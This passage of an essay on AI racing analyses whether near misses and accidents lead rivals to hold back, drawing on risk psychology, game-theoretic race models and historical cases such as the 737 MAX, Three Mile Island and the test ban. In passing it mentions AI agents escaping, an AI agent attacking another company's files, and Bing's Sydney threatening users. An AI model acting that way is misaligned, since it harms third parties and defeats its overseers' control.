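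In another experiment, participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to choose whether to drive on with a severe sandstorm forecast. They knew that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same failure data, but told only one of them about near misses, earlier storms that the rover had come through unharmed. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 Harvard Business Review article, Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported that three-quarters of the near-miss group drove on, compared with 13% of the other group.

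Both groups put the risk of failure at 40%, but the near-miss group was more comfortable with it, so Dillon and Tinsley distinguish felt risk from calculated risk. A rival's behaviour is therefore harder to predict than the threshold formula suggests. After a near miss, B might honestly tell A that its estimate of the danger hasn't changed, but still become more willing to race.

Surviving a risk can be evidence of safety. Suppose the rover's operators had no reliable figure for the chance of failure in each storm and thought 40% and 5% equally likely. After three storms without damage, they should put only a 20% probability on the higher figure. An AI company whose agents have escaped several times without doing harm can make the same argument. But the participants in the experiment had a figure and still accepted it after reading about the earlier storms, so learning from survival doesn't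 explain why they drove on.

Similar effects appear with more familiar hazards. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people who had experienced a near miss chose less insurance and were less willing to evacuate. According to Newswise, professional risk experts also behaved less protectively. Evidence from real hurricanes is more mixed. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran approached later that season. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, notes that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's 1998 study of the two storms did not find that the false alarm had discouraged people from evacuating.

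One explanation is that people can interpret a near miss in two ways. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared these interpretations in scenarios about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and oil rigs. People took more risk afterwards if they saw the near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. A reminder of how close the harm had come could be enough to produce the second interpretation. Whoever describes an AI incident first may therefore have considerable influence over its effect. However, the participants mostly made hypothetical choices and had no competitor, whereas a laboratory in a race has a strong incentive to see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen.

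### Laughed off, or blamed on someone else

*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, argues against expecting any warning shots because near misses are ambiguous. Gwern writes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so people who promise to worry about AI after one are promising only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug that engineers have already fixed.

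Gwern also expects early misbehaviour to look incompetent and even endearing, much as a small child's threat to kill someone is funny. The main example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in early 2023. Microsoft patched it, and people turned its threats into memes and songs. By the time later models could imitate Sydney, hardly anyone found the imitation remarkable. Gwern compares this to the "normalization of deviance" behind many industrial accidents, in which people get used to small departures from safe practice because nothing bad follows.

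This argument works best against incidents that harm nobody. The July attack had a victim, and an attack on another company is much harder to find endearing. But a harmful incident can be blamed on misuse instead, as in the bioweapon example from If Anyone Builds It. On the site, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares add that the terrorist in that example might first have to trick the model into helping. The laboratories could then say that a cleverer model would have seen through the trick, and that the remedy is therefore to make AI more intelligent.

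Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning that everyone noticed and few acted on. Some experts had long feared that a laboratory leak would start a pandemic, and researchers still dispute whether one did. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of a leak should have been enough to end the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous. By their account, such research was still largely unrestricted worldwide as of August 2025, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Governments never agreed on what the pandemic implied for laboratories. Some governments also have reasons to keep the cause of an accident in dispute. The Soviet Union, for example, blamed anthrax deaths near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk on tainted meat.

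Investigators can sometimes settle what an accident means by finding out what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts this with AI companies, which retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model produced it. If that is right, people are likely to disagree for longer about what an AI incident means than about what an engineering failure means. The circumstances of an incident are less open to dispute, since logs can show what an agent did and which safeguards were missing, though not why the agent acted as it did.

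#### Deciding beforehand what would count

Yudkowsky and Soares still see a use for warning shots, but they think people must prepare for them so that officials who already understand the danger can act when one comes. Preparation also answers Gwern's charge of circularity. If a laboratory says in advance which observations would change its mind, a warning shot is no longer just whatever happens to convince it.

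In the example of the deleted files, B might have announced a year earlier that it would treat an unprompted attack by an AI agent as strong evidence of danger. After the attack, B would find it embarrassing to call the same event a network fault. A would also have more reason to expect B to agree, which is the assurance A lacked. The proposed registry of companies' emergency plans could record such announcements.

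A game from Acemoglu and colleagues shows more formally why deciding early can be better. Two partners must choose the same plan, and they are 60% sure that conditions favour plan X. If conditions do favour X, they get 2 each for choosing X together and nothing for choosing Y together. Otherwise, they get 1 each for choosing Y together and nothing for choosing X together. If they choose different plans, each gets 0.5 either way. If they choose now, both pick X and expect 1.2 each. If they wait for evidence that both will read correctly, they expect 1.6 each. But if each expects the other to draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence, they will pick different plans and get 0.5 each, so they would do better to choose before it arrives.

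Laboratories have less in common than these partners, since each would like the other to bear the burden of caution. A company can also word its announcement so narrowly that no real event fits it. And well-prepared people may attach their own conclusion to an event that doesn't support it. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges this, citing US officials who already wanted to topple the Iraqi government and used the September 11 attacks to justify doing so.

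### The Boeing 737 MAX

People can keep disagreeing about what one accident means, then change their interpretation within days of a second, as happened when two airliners of the same new model crashed less than five months apart.

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS had responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. MCAS relied on that single sensor, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

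The whole aviation industry knew about the crash, but there were at least three explanations for it. Critics of the design blamed MCAS, software that could overpower a crew because of one bad sensor reading. Others blamed maintenance, since the airline's engineers had replaced the sensor the day before and had let the plane fly again after it had problems. The pilots' response was open to criticism too, because another crew had the same fault on the same plane the previous evening, switched off the electric trim that MCAS used, and landed safely.

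That flight was the kind of near miss that Dillon and Tinsley studied. People could see it as proof that a trained crew could handle the fault, or as a crash that almost happened. Boeing cited the crew's response after Indonesian investigators published their preliminary findings in November. It had already issued a bulletin referring pilots to the existing procedure for unwanted trim movements, and it was working on a software fix. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to put the advice in their flight manuals but left the planes in service.

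The FAA also had internal evidence. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency relied on the pilots' procedure as a stopgap until the new software was ready. The public learned of the estimate only a year later, at a congressional hearing.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, pointing out that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after take-off. Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA said it saw no basis for a grounding. On 13 March, Canada grounded the plane after comparing satellite tracks of the two flights. The United States did so hours later, citing refined satellite data and evidence from the wreckage.

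#### What the second crash added

Most regulators acted after the Ethiopian crash, when investigators had barely begun work. The crash was about as deadly and as public as the Lion Air one, but it undermined the explanations that applied only to Lion Air. Poor maintenance in Indonesia couldn't explain a crash by an Ethiopian airline with a good reputation, and Boeing had by then told pilots everywhere what to do. Anyone who still thought the design was sound had to believe that two similar accidents were unrelated.

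To illustrate how strong this effect can be with invented numbers, suppose two regulators disagreed about the Lion Air crash as A and B did about the deleted files, with one putting the chance of a serious design fault at 79% and the other at 30%. Suppose both also thought a second, similar crash within five months had a 20% chance of happening if the design was at fault and a 1% chance if it wasn't. The Ethiopian crash would then multiply each regulator's odds of a design fault by twenty, raising the first's estimate from 79% to 99% and the second's from 30% to 90%. The gap between them would shrink from 49 points to 9, even though neither had changed its mind about the first crash.

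The Lion Air crash also prepared people to understand the Ethiopian one. For months, pilots, journalists and engineers had discussed a specific fault that would make the plane climb and dive erratically after take-off. When satellite data showed the Ethiopian plane doing something similar, they already knew what it might mean. Regulators also had an obvious and familiar response, which was to ground the plane until Boeing fixed it.

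Some regulators, however, grounded the MAX without being persuaded about the cause. China acted before it had any technical evidence from Ethiopia, and each grounding made it harder for the remaining regulators to justify waiting. Most of them lost little by grounding another country's aircraft, since their airlines could fly other planes. The FAA, which had certified the MAX and oversaw its manufacturer, was the last major regulator to act. Rival AI laboratories are more like the FAA, because the interpretation that doesn't call for action also protects their own product.

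Repeated AI incidents may also be less informative than the Ethiopian crash. If bad maintenance at Lion Air had caused the first crash, there would have been no reason to expect another one elsewhere, so the second crash counted heavily against that explanation. But a sceptic who blames AI escapes on badly configured laboratory networks, or on models imitating science fiction, already expects more escapes and doesn't have to reconsider when they happen. A later incident would test those explanations only if the network was secure, or if investigators could show that the model wasn't playing a role.

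## When rivals agree about the danger and race anyway

Most regulators could ground the 737 MAX without losing much themselves, but an AI company that holds back may lose its market to a rival that doesn't. Premise 1 is that rivals would accept this risk if each were sure enough that the others would hold back too. It is false if a company could gain so much by racing alone that it would race even if it were certain its rivals would hold back.

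### One payoff changes the game

In the earlier game between two laboratories, a laboratory that raced alone when the danger was real got 3, less than the 4 it would get if both held back. Suppose it gets 5 instead. Its payoffs when the danger is real are then:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 5 | 2 |

Each laboratory now gets 1 more by racing than by restraining if its rival restrains, and 2 more if its rival races. The assurance game has therefore become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both laboratories race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each if both had restrained.

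Common knowledge of the danger does not produce restraint here. Even if both heads of safety watched an outside tester present the same alarming results, each laboratory would still gain more by racing and could be sure that the other would race. A warning shot that everyone saw and interpreted the same way would not produce restraint either.

If a laboratory that races alone gets a payoff of T, one that is certain of the danger has reason to hold back only if it is at least 2/(6 − T) confident that its rival will too. That threshold is 67% when T is 3, 80% when T is 3.5 and 100% when T is 4. Above 4, no level of confidence is enough. Two executives who differ only slightly about the value of a lead may therefore disagree about whether any assurance from a rival could justify restraint.

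### When the danger makes restraint possible

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when a real race would have one structure or the other. In their model, two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to reach AGI. The first to reach it receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, representing the added risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x, below one half, of reaching AGI first.

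The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, before subtracting c, the harm it expects from the added danger. Suppose coming first is worth 100 (A), coming second is worth 20 (B), and a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating a faster one (x). Accelerating alone then gains 0.25 × 80, or 20. If c is 15, both countries race. If c is 25, both can hold back, though they may still both race if each expects the other to.

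A warning shot that raised both countries' estimate of c from 15 to 25 would therefore make premise 1 true, but each country would still need assurance that the other would hold back. With these payoffs, the confidence each needs in its rival is the advantage from accelerating divided by c, which is 20/25, or 80%. If the event raised their estimate of c to 40, the required confidence would fall to 50%.

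*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, reaches a similar conclusion from simpler payoffs, in which neither side gains or loses if nobody builds superintelligence. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the probability of doom exceeds 10%. The essay points out that this threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be. However, the worse losing would be, the more confident each side must be that the other will hold back. At a 20% probability of doom, each side must be 44% sure of this if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 71% sure if losing is five times as bad. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe the race as a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

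Repeated interaction can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. Abraham and colleagues find that this works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when, in the meantime, both sides benefit more from joint caution than from joint acceleration. Each side must also be able to detect cheating. The threat is weak close to AGI because there may be no later round in which to carry it out.

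### Why the cost of disaster cancels

Tan argues that a greater danger won't slow the race at all. His model has two players, with the United States and China in mind, who each have the option to deploy AGI. The first to do so becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. The model has five quantities:

- V is the value of AGI that works as intended.
- π is the probability that it does, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
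- D is the cost of disaster if it doesn't, and each player bears this cost in full.
- I is what the leader spends on deployment.
- S is the follower's share of the prize.

The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. Both payoffs contain the same term, (1 − π)D, so it disappears when one subtracts one payoff from the other. Leading is better when

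V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

This condition doesn't contain D. A player who waits suffers the same disaster as one who deploys, so the size of the disaster gives neither player a reason to wait.

Suppose the winner takes everything, so S = 0, and let V = 30, I = 10 and π = 0.8. The table shows what a player gets at three different costs of disaster:

| Cost of disaster (D) | It deploys first | The rival deploys first | Nobody deploys |
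|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | −4 | 0 |
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 0 |
| 500 | −86 | −100 | 0 |

In every row, deploying first is worth 14 more than coming second. In the last two rows, each player expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it would lose more by letting the rival go first. Tan calls this range of values the "suicide region". Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, shows that when the winner takes everything, the region exists for any expected damage above zero and widens as the damage increases.

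Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. If neither country can destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, a country that waits stays safe, so more destructive weapons make attacking less attractive. Waiting doesn't protect a player in the AGI race. A warning shot might convince both players that D is 500 instead of 100, but the advantage of going first would still be 14. Tan concludes that the warning shot will not slow them unless it leads someone to change the payoffs.

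### What the cancellation depends on

Tan compares leading only with following, which assumes that the rival will deploy if one waits. The last column of the table drops that assumption. At D = 100, a player certain that the rival would never deploy would wait, getting 0 instead of −6. At D = 20, the same player would still deploy, for a payoff of 10. So a warning shot that raised both players' estimate of D from 20 to 100 would make it possible for mutual trust to stop the race.

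Tan doesn't calculate how much trust this would take, but it follows from his payoffs. If the rival will hold back for good with probability q, waiting yields −(1 − q) × 0.2D and deploying first yields 14 − 0.2D. Waiting is at least as good when q ≥ 14/(0.2D), or 70/D. The player needs 70% confidence if D is 100 but only 14% if D is 500. Abraham and colleagues' model has the same rule, in which the threshold is the advantage of going first divided by the expected loss from the danger. The danger cancels out completely only when q is zero, so Tan's result shows that fear of disaster can't stop a player who is sure the rival will go ahead, but not that a warning shot can't work.

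Tan would reply that once a race is under way, nobody has grounds for much confidence, though he allows that reliable monitoring could restore it for a time. The promise in this calculation also has to be permanent, so a rival who waits two years and then deploys would break it.

Another assumption is that a disaster harms both players equally. If the leader loses more than the follower, only the shared loss cancels out, and the leader's extra loss makes waiting more attractive. With the numbers above, deploying first stops being worthwhile once that extra loss exceeds 70, because a 20% chance of losing 70 is an expected loss of 14. Survivable accidents often do more harm to whoever causes them, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to their own systems. The assumption is most plausible for extinction, and much less plausible for the smaller disasters that a warning shot might lead people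 to expect.

The result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. Many people in power seem to believe this. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes Donald Trump as saying that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". If the follower could instead count on 30% of the prize in the example, going first would no longer be worth it. With an equal split, it would never be worth it, however large the prize. But D cancels even when the players share the prize, so a warning shot would slow them only if it led them to agree to share.

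A promise to share, or at least not to crush the loser, is hard to believe. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty for breaking the promise that looks large today may look trivial to a country with overwhelming power, and the leaders who make the promise may not be the ones who have to keep it. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if the other countries are unsure whether AI will bring such power.

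Finally, Tan treats a warning shot as news about how bad a disaster would be. It may instead be news about how likely one is. That would lower π, the chance of success, which matters even in his model because the leader wins the prize only if the system works. With a prize of 30 and a cost of 10, neither player wants to go first once both put the chance of success below one in three. But with a prize of 1,000, they will still race when that chance is 2%.

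### Speeding up because the rival is less safe

Tan's second result is more troubling, because it implies that a warning shot can speed up a race. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of working safely and its rival's has only a 70% chance. It then has an extra reason to go first, which is to stop the rival from causing a disaster. When the winner takes everything, the gain from leading instead of following is

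π(self) × V − I + D × [π(self) − π(rival)].

The last term, which Tan calls the saviour premium, grows with D, so a player that fears disaster more will deploy first for a smaller prize. With a deployment cost of 10, the prize must be worth more than 10 when D is 20, but only more than 6.25 when D is 50. When D reaches 100, the player deploys even if the prize is worth nothing.

Each player can believe that it is the safer one. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified staying at the front by saying that leaving it to others would be dangerous. A public failure at one company could strengthen this belief among its rivals, who may conclude that the company is careless and that they had better win.

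If the laboratory that failed accepts that its methods are less safe than its rival's, the last term of the formula is negative, and a larger D makes that laboratory wait longer. A warning shot could therefore slow the laboratory that caused it while speeding up the others.

Again, the player speeds up because it is sure that the rival will deploy. If there is some chance that the rival will hold back, waiting could avoid disaster altogether. With a prize of 30 and D at 100, a player that thinks the rival is less safe needs to be 80% confident that the rival will hold back before it is better off waiting, compared with 70% when it thinks both are equally safe. The 80% threshold falls as D grows, but never below one third. A player that thinks the rival is reckless is also unlikely to trust its promises much.

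### How an event can change the payoffs

Besides changing what the racers believe, the event can lead legislators, courts, customers and insurers to change the payoff from racing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if a laboratory incurs a penalty f whenever it races, a lone racer gets 5 − f, and each gets 2 − f when both race. If both are certain of the danger, restraint is a best choice when q ≥ 2 − f.

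| Penalty for racing (f) | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|
| 0 | Restraint impossible |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.25 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 2 or more | None |

A penalty between 1 and 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where common knowledge of the danger is useful again. With a penalty above 2, a laboratory that is certain of the danger holds back regardless of what it expects its rival to do. With a penalty above 3, a laboratory holds back even if it thinks there is no danger.

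#### Liability and regulation

Tan proposes that a developer post collateral before deployment, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and lose it if it deploys without independent safety certification. The developer has to post the money in advance because nobody could collect it after a true catastrophe. Tan calculates that the liability should be twice D, since each of the two players would lose D in the disaster. He acknowledges that no company or state could post that much against global ruin, but smaller sums would still delay deployment. In the example with a prize of 30, a liability of 70 would be enough if the developer paid only when its system failed, while 14 would be enough if it was certain to forfeit the money for deploying without a certificate.

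A company that expects to win everything may decide to accept liability and race anyway. Tan therefore wants to combine liability with prize-sharing, which reduces the reward for going first. Legislators need time to pass such rules, so a warning shot shortly before AGI would probably come too late.

One experiment gives reason to doubt that higher penalties alone will change much. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants facing a maximum of 90% played no more safely than those facing 60%.

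The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. There was weaker evidence that being ahead made people more cautious and falling behind made them less cautious. These patterns come from exploratory analyses. The experiment also doesn't test Tan's cancellation, because the risk was private. Still, it suggests that laboratories may respond more to each other's conduct than a calculation of penalties implies, so a rule that visibly stops the rival may work better than a larger fine.

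#### Customers, insurers and voters

Customers and insurers can penalize racing without a new law. A hospital that sees an AI agent delete another company's files may switch to a supplier with better safeguards, which reduces what a laboratory gains by rushing. An insurer could refuse to cover damage from systems that no outsider has tested. But customers may also want the most capable model available, especially for cyberdefence, and a frightening demonstration of its power could increase sales.

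Voters can turn a risk that the racers share into one that a company or politician bears alone. An executive may not worry about a disaster that would also destroy her rivals, but she will care about losing her operating licence. Abraham and colleagues suggest that minor accidents could cause a public backlash that stalls development and shrinks the first-mover advantage. In their formula, the advantage shrinks if a cautious country's chance of winning rises. In the numerical example, raising that chance from 25% to 40% would cut the gain from accelerating alone from 20 to 8, which is less than the loss of 15 from the danger. The game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, even if nobody had changed their mind about the danger.

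#### Inspection

Inspection makes a laboratory more confident that its rival is holding back. This helps most in an assurance game, where a laboratory will hold back if it can see its rival doing the same. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the laboratory would only learn that it can race alone and get a payoff of 5. For inspection to help there, someone must first change the payoffs, or the race must last long enough for each side to punish cheating.

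A company or state that objects to inspectors in its data centres usually fears losing its secrets. A public AI failure can make refusing inspections harder, because voters and investors will ask what the company or state is hiding. The failure may also give a leader who already wanted inspections an excuse to accept them without looking weak.

Tan expects inspection to work well while AGI is distant. If a player can verify that its rival won't be able to deploy for years, it can wait until deployment is worth the risk. When AGI is close, the same information can be dangerous, because a player who learns that its rival is about to win may rush to deploy an unsafe system. He therefore proposes pairing inspection with prize-sharing.

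### Who needs common knowledge?

If a government imposes a large enough penalty on every laboratory it governs, the laboratories don't need common knowledge of the danger or a shared interpretation of the event, so premise 4 matters much less for them. A sceptical chief executive who blames the event on a badly configured network will still obey a licensing rule if the penalty for breaking it exceeds what the laboratory could gain by racing.

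The people who make the rule may have a coordination problem of their own. A legislator may be willing to vote for strict limits if most colleagues do, but not want to propose them alone and look hostile to industry. A public event can reassure such legislators, for the reasons Chwe gave. Customers and insurers need less of this reassurance. A hospital, for example, can change suppliers to protect its own records without knowing what other hospitals think.

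Inspection requires rivals to have common knowledge of each other's conduct rather than of the danger. Each has to know that the other has passed inspection and that its own pass is known to the other. An inspector could achieve this by publishing both results together, even if the rivals disagreed about why restraint was worthwhile.

When the racers are governments, no authority can fine them both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that regulation is difficult beyond a state's own borders. It also relays a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. If Washington penalises its own companies and Beijing does not, China may take the lead. Each government therefore has to be confident that the other will impose similar limits. A public event can help by showing each that the other faces the same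 pressure at home.

Kapelko objects that Tan's remedies all need an enforcer with authority over everyone, and proposes a voluntary scheme instead. An intermediary would arrange deals in which laboratories share computing power and data, charge a fee on each, and spend the money on alignment research. Laboratories would join because the deals benefit them, and the intermediary would exclude any that bypassed it. But the deals speed up AI development, so the scheme slows the race towards disaster only if the research improves safety without adding much to capabilities.

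## Accidents after which rivals changed their behaviour

Game theory shows when restraint is possible, but not whether a real accident has ever led to it. The closest historical cases are two reactor accidents, a hydrogen bomb test that went wrong and a series of collisions between American and Soviet warships. Rivals changed their behaviour in every case, so these cases can show how an accident leads to joint action, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

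### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the news was out within hours, and two days later the governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave. Every other electricity company with a reactor knew that its customers and regulators had heard the same news.

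John Selby, the head of one such company, described the industry's reaction later that year in *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*. He said that eight senior executives had formed a committee in April to direct the response, since nuclear power was now "on trial, probably for its life". By December the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set benchmarks for running reactors and to inspect every plant against them. INPO started 1980 with a budget of $11 million, and its president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first captain of the first nuclear submarine. The companies lent it experienced operators, who would inspect other companies' plants and take home what they learned.

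The companies disagreed little about the cause. Their own technical centre reconstructed the accident from instrument charts and computer records rather than anyone's memory, and published a 380-page report by the end of July. It found about two dozen contributing factors, and a slight change in almost any one of them could have prevented the damage. Two official inquiries reached many of the same conclusions, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, and most companies could recognise poor training as a problem in their own plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's transcript of a March 1980 hearing, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), records INPO's chairman, William Lee, admitting that the industry had equated safety with regulatory compliance.

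#### Hostages of each other

The standard account of what followed is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over a hundred interviews. The companies were hostages in the sense that they could all lose their reactors because of an accident at the worst-run plant in the country. The public and its representatives were unlikely to distinguish carefully between good and bad operators after another accident.

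A company could do little alone to reduce the chance of an accident somewhere in the industry. As a rough calculation, suppose that seventy reactors, about the number then operating in the United States, each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is then 6.8%. If a company with one reactor makes it perfectly safe, the chance falls only to 6.7%. If all the companies halve their risk, it falls to 3.4%. Each company therefore had good reason to care about the others' training and to pay for inspections.

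INPO also gave the companies common knowledge of one another's performance without telling the public. It graded each plant, and at a yearly meeting its president showed the chief executives everyone's grades, so an executive with a bad grade knew that all his peers had seen it.

#### What else could explain it

Insurance gave the companies a more direct reason to join. Selby expected INPO membership to become a condition of new insurance against accident costs. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that the companies had belatedly realised that the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, made them one another's insurers. But in 1979 the Act capped each company's liability for an accident elsewhere at $5 million per reactor, so they probably feared losing their own reactors more.

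The companies also wanted to act before the government did. Lee dated the idea for INPO to April and May, before President Carter's commission of inquiry recommended in October that the industry set its own standards of excellence. Some critics thought the industry got too much of what it wanted. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes a Nuclear Regulatory Commission official who complained in 1987 that his agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

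More importantly, unlike AI developers, these companies hardly competed. Most had a local monopoly, so a company that spent more on training didn't lose customers to one that spent less. Carter had also urged the agencies that set electricity prices to let companies recover their safety costs promptly. Premise 1 was easy to satisfy because no company could get ahead by spending less on safety.

The companies also did not agree to build fewer reactors. The regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, but orders for new plants had collapsed before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, later wrote that the nuclear era was drawing to a close, and cited a plant that its owners had deferred indefinitely at 60% complete, after investing $2.1 billion. The accident added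 to the cost of building reactors, but was only one of several reasons construction slowed.

### Castle Bravo and the test ban

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners had expected a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited atolls, and the Americans evacuated 236 islanders from them. The fallout also contaminated all 23 men on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area.

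The government had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) recounts that the secret came out when the boat reached port on 14 March with its crew ill. One crew member died that September. American officials blamed a shift in the wind for the fallout. At a press conference meant to limit the damage, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, alarmed people further by acknowledging that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city.

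Nobody doubted that the bomb had contaminated the fishermen, but people disagreed about whether the much thinner fallout drifting around the world was harming everyone else. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that it was, though its own studies had raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) is the fullest short history of the negotiations that followed. It cites a 2001 American government study that tentatively attributed more than 11,000 deaths in the United States to fallout.

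#### From protest to moratorium

Within weeks, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the Soviet Union could use a halt to catch up and then break it. President Eisenhower liked the idea of a moratorium, partly because he thought the world saw Americans as warmongers, but he was reluctant to overrule the Commission. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 tests in the atmosphere.

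Protests against nuclear testing had spread around the world by 1958, but the deadlock broke only when the Soviet Union announced at the end of March that it was halting its tests. This put the United States under great pressure to follow. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether each side could detect cheating by the other. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did too. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union rushed through their last tests in September and October, then stopped.

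The moratorium lasted almost three years. Both superpowers gave up tests that many of their generals wanted, so the moratorium meets the definition of restraint better than anything the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. But each side could resume at will, and the Soviet Union did on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over the status of West Berlin. The United States followed within weeks. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including a Soviet bomb of 50 megatons.

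#### Fallout or the Cuban missile crisis?

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. On 5 August 1963 they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The missile crisis may not deserve most of the credit for the treaty.

The dates suggest that the crisis played a smaller role. The moratorium came four years before it, and the United States first proposed a ban limited to these kinds of test in 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected the idea until late spring 1963. Burr and Montford write that the crisis increased both sides' interest in an agreement, but they also credit secret letters between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by President Kennedy that June. The crisis therefore helps to explain why the two sides settled in 1963,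 but it explains much less about why they were considering a test ban.

Fallout explains that better, and it also fits what the treaty banned, since tests in the open air spread the most radiation. But the superpowers also chose to ban atmospheric tests because they could detect each other's from a distance, whereas an underground test could resemble an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They had lowered their demand from 20 visits a year to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6, but the Soviets would accept 2 or 3 at most. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Both superpowers also wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, with Washington most worried about China and Moscow about West Germany.

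Because the superpowers could not agree on inspection, the treaty did not ban underground testing, the part of a ban that would have done most to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers to develop weapons by making underground testing routine. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty only on conditions that included further testing. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the United States has carried out 1,030 nuclear tests, most of them underground.

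### Chernobyl

Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The authorities evacuated the neighbouring town the next day but made no public announcement. On the morning of 28 April, a worker at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, more than a thousand kilometres away, set off a radiation alarm. The Swedes first suspected their own reactor, then worked out from the wind and the mix of radioactive particles that the source was in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences.

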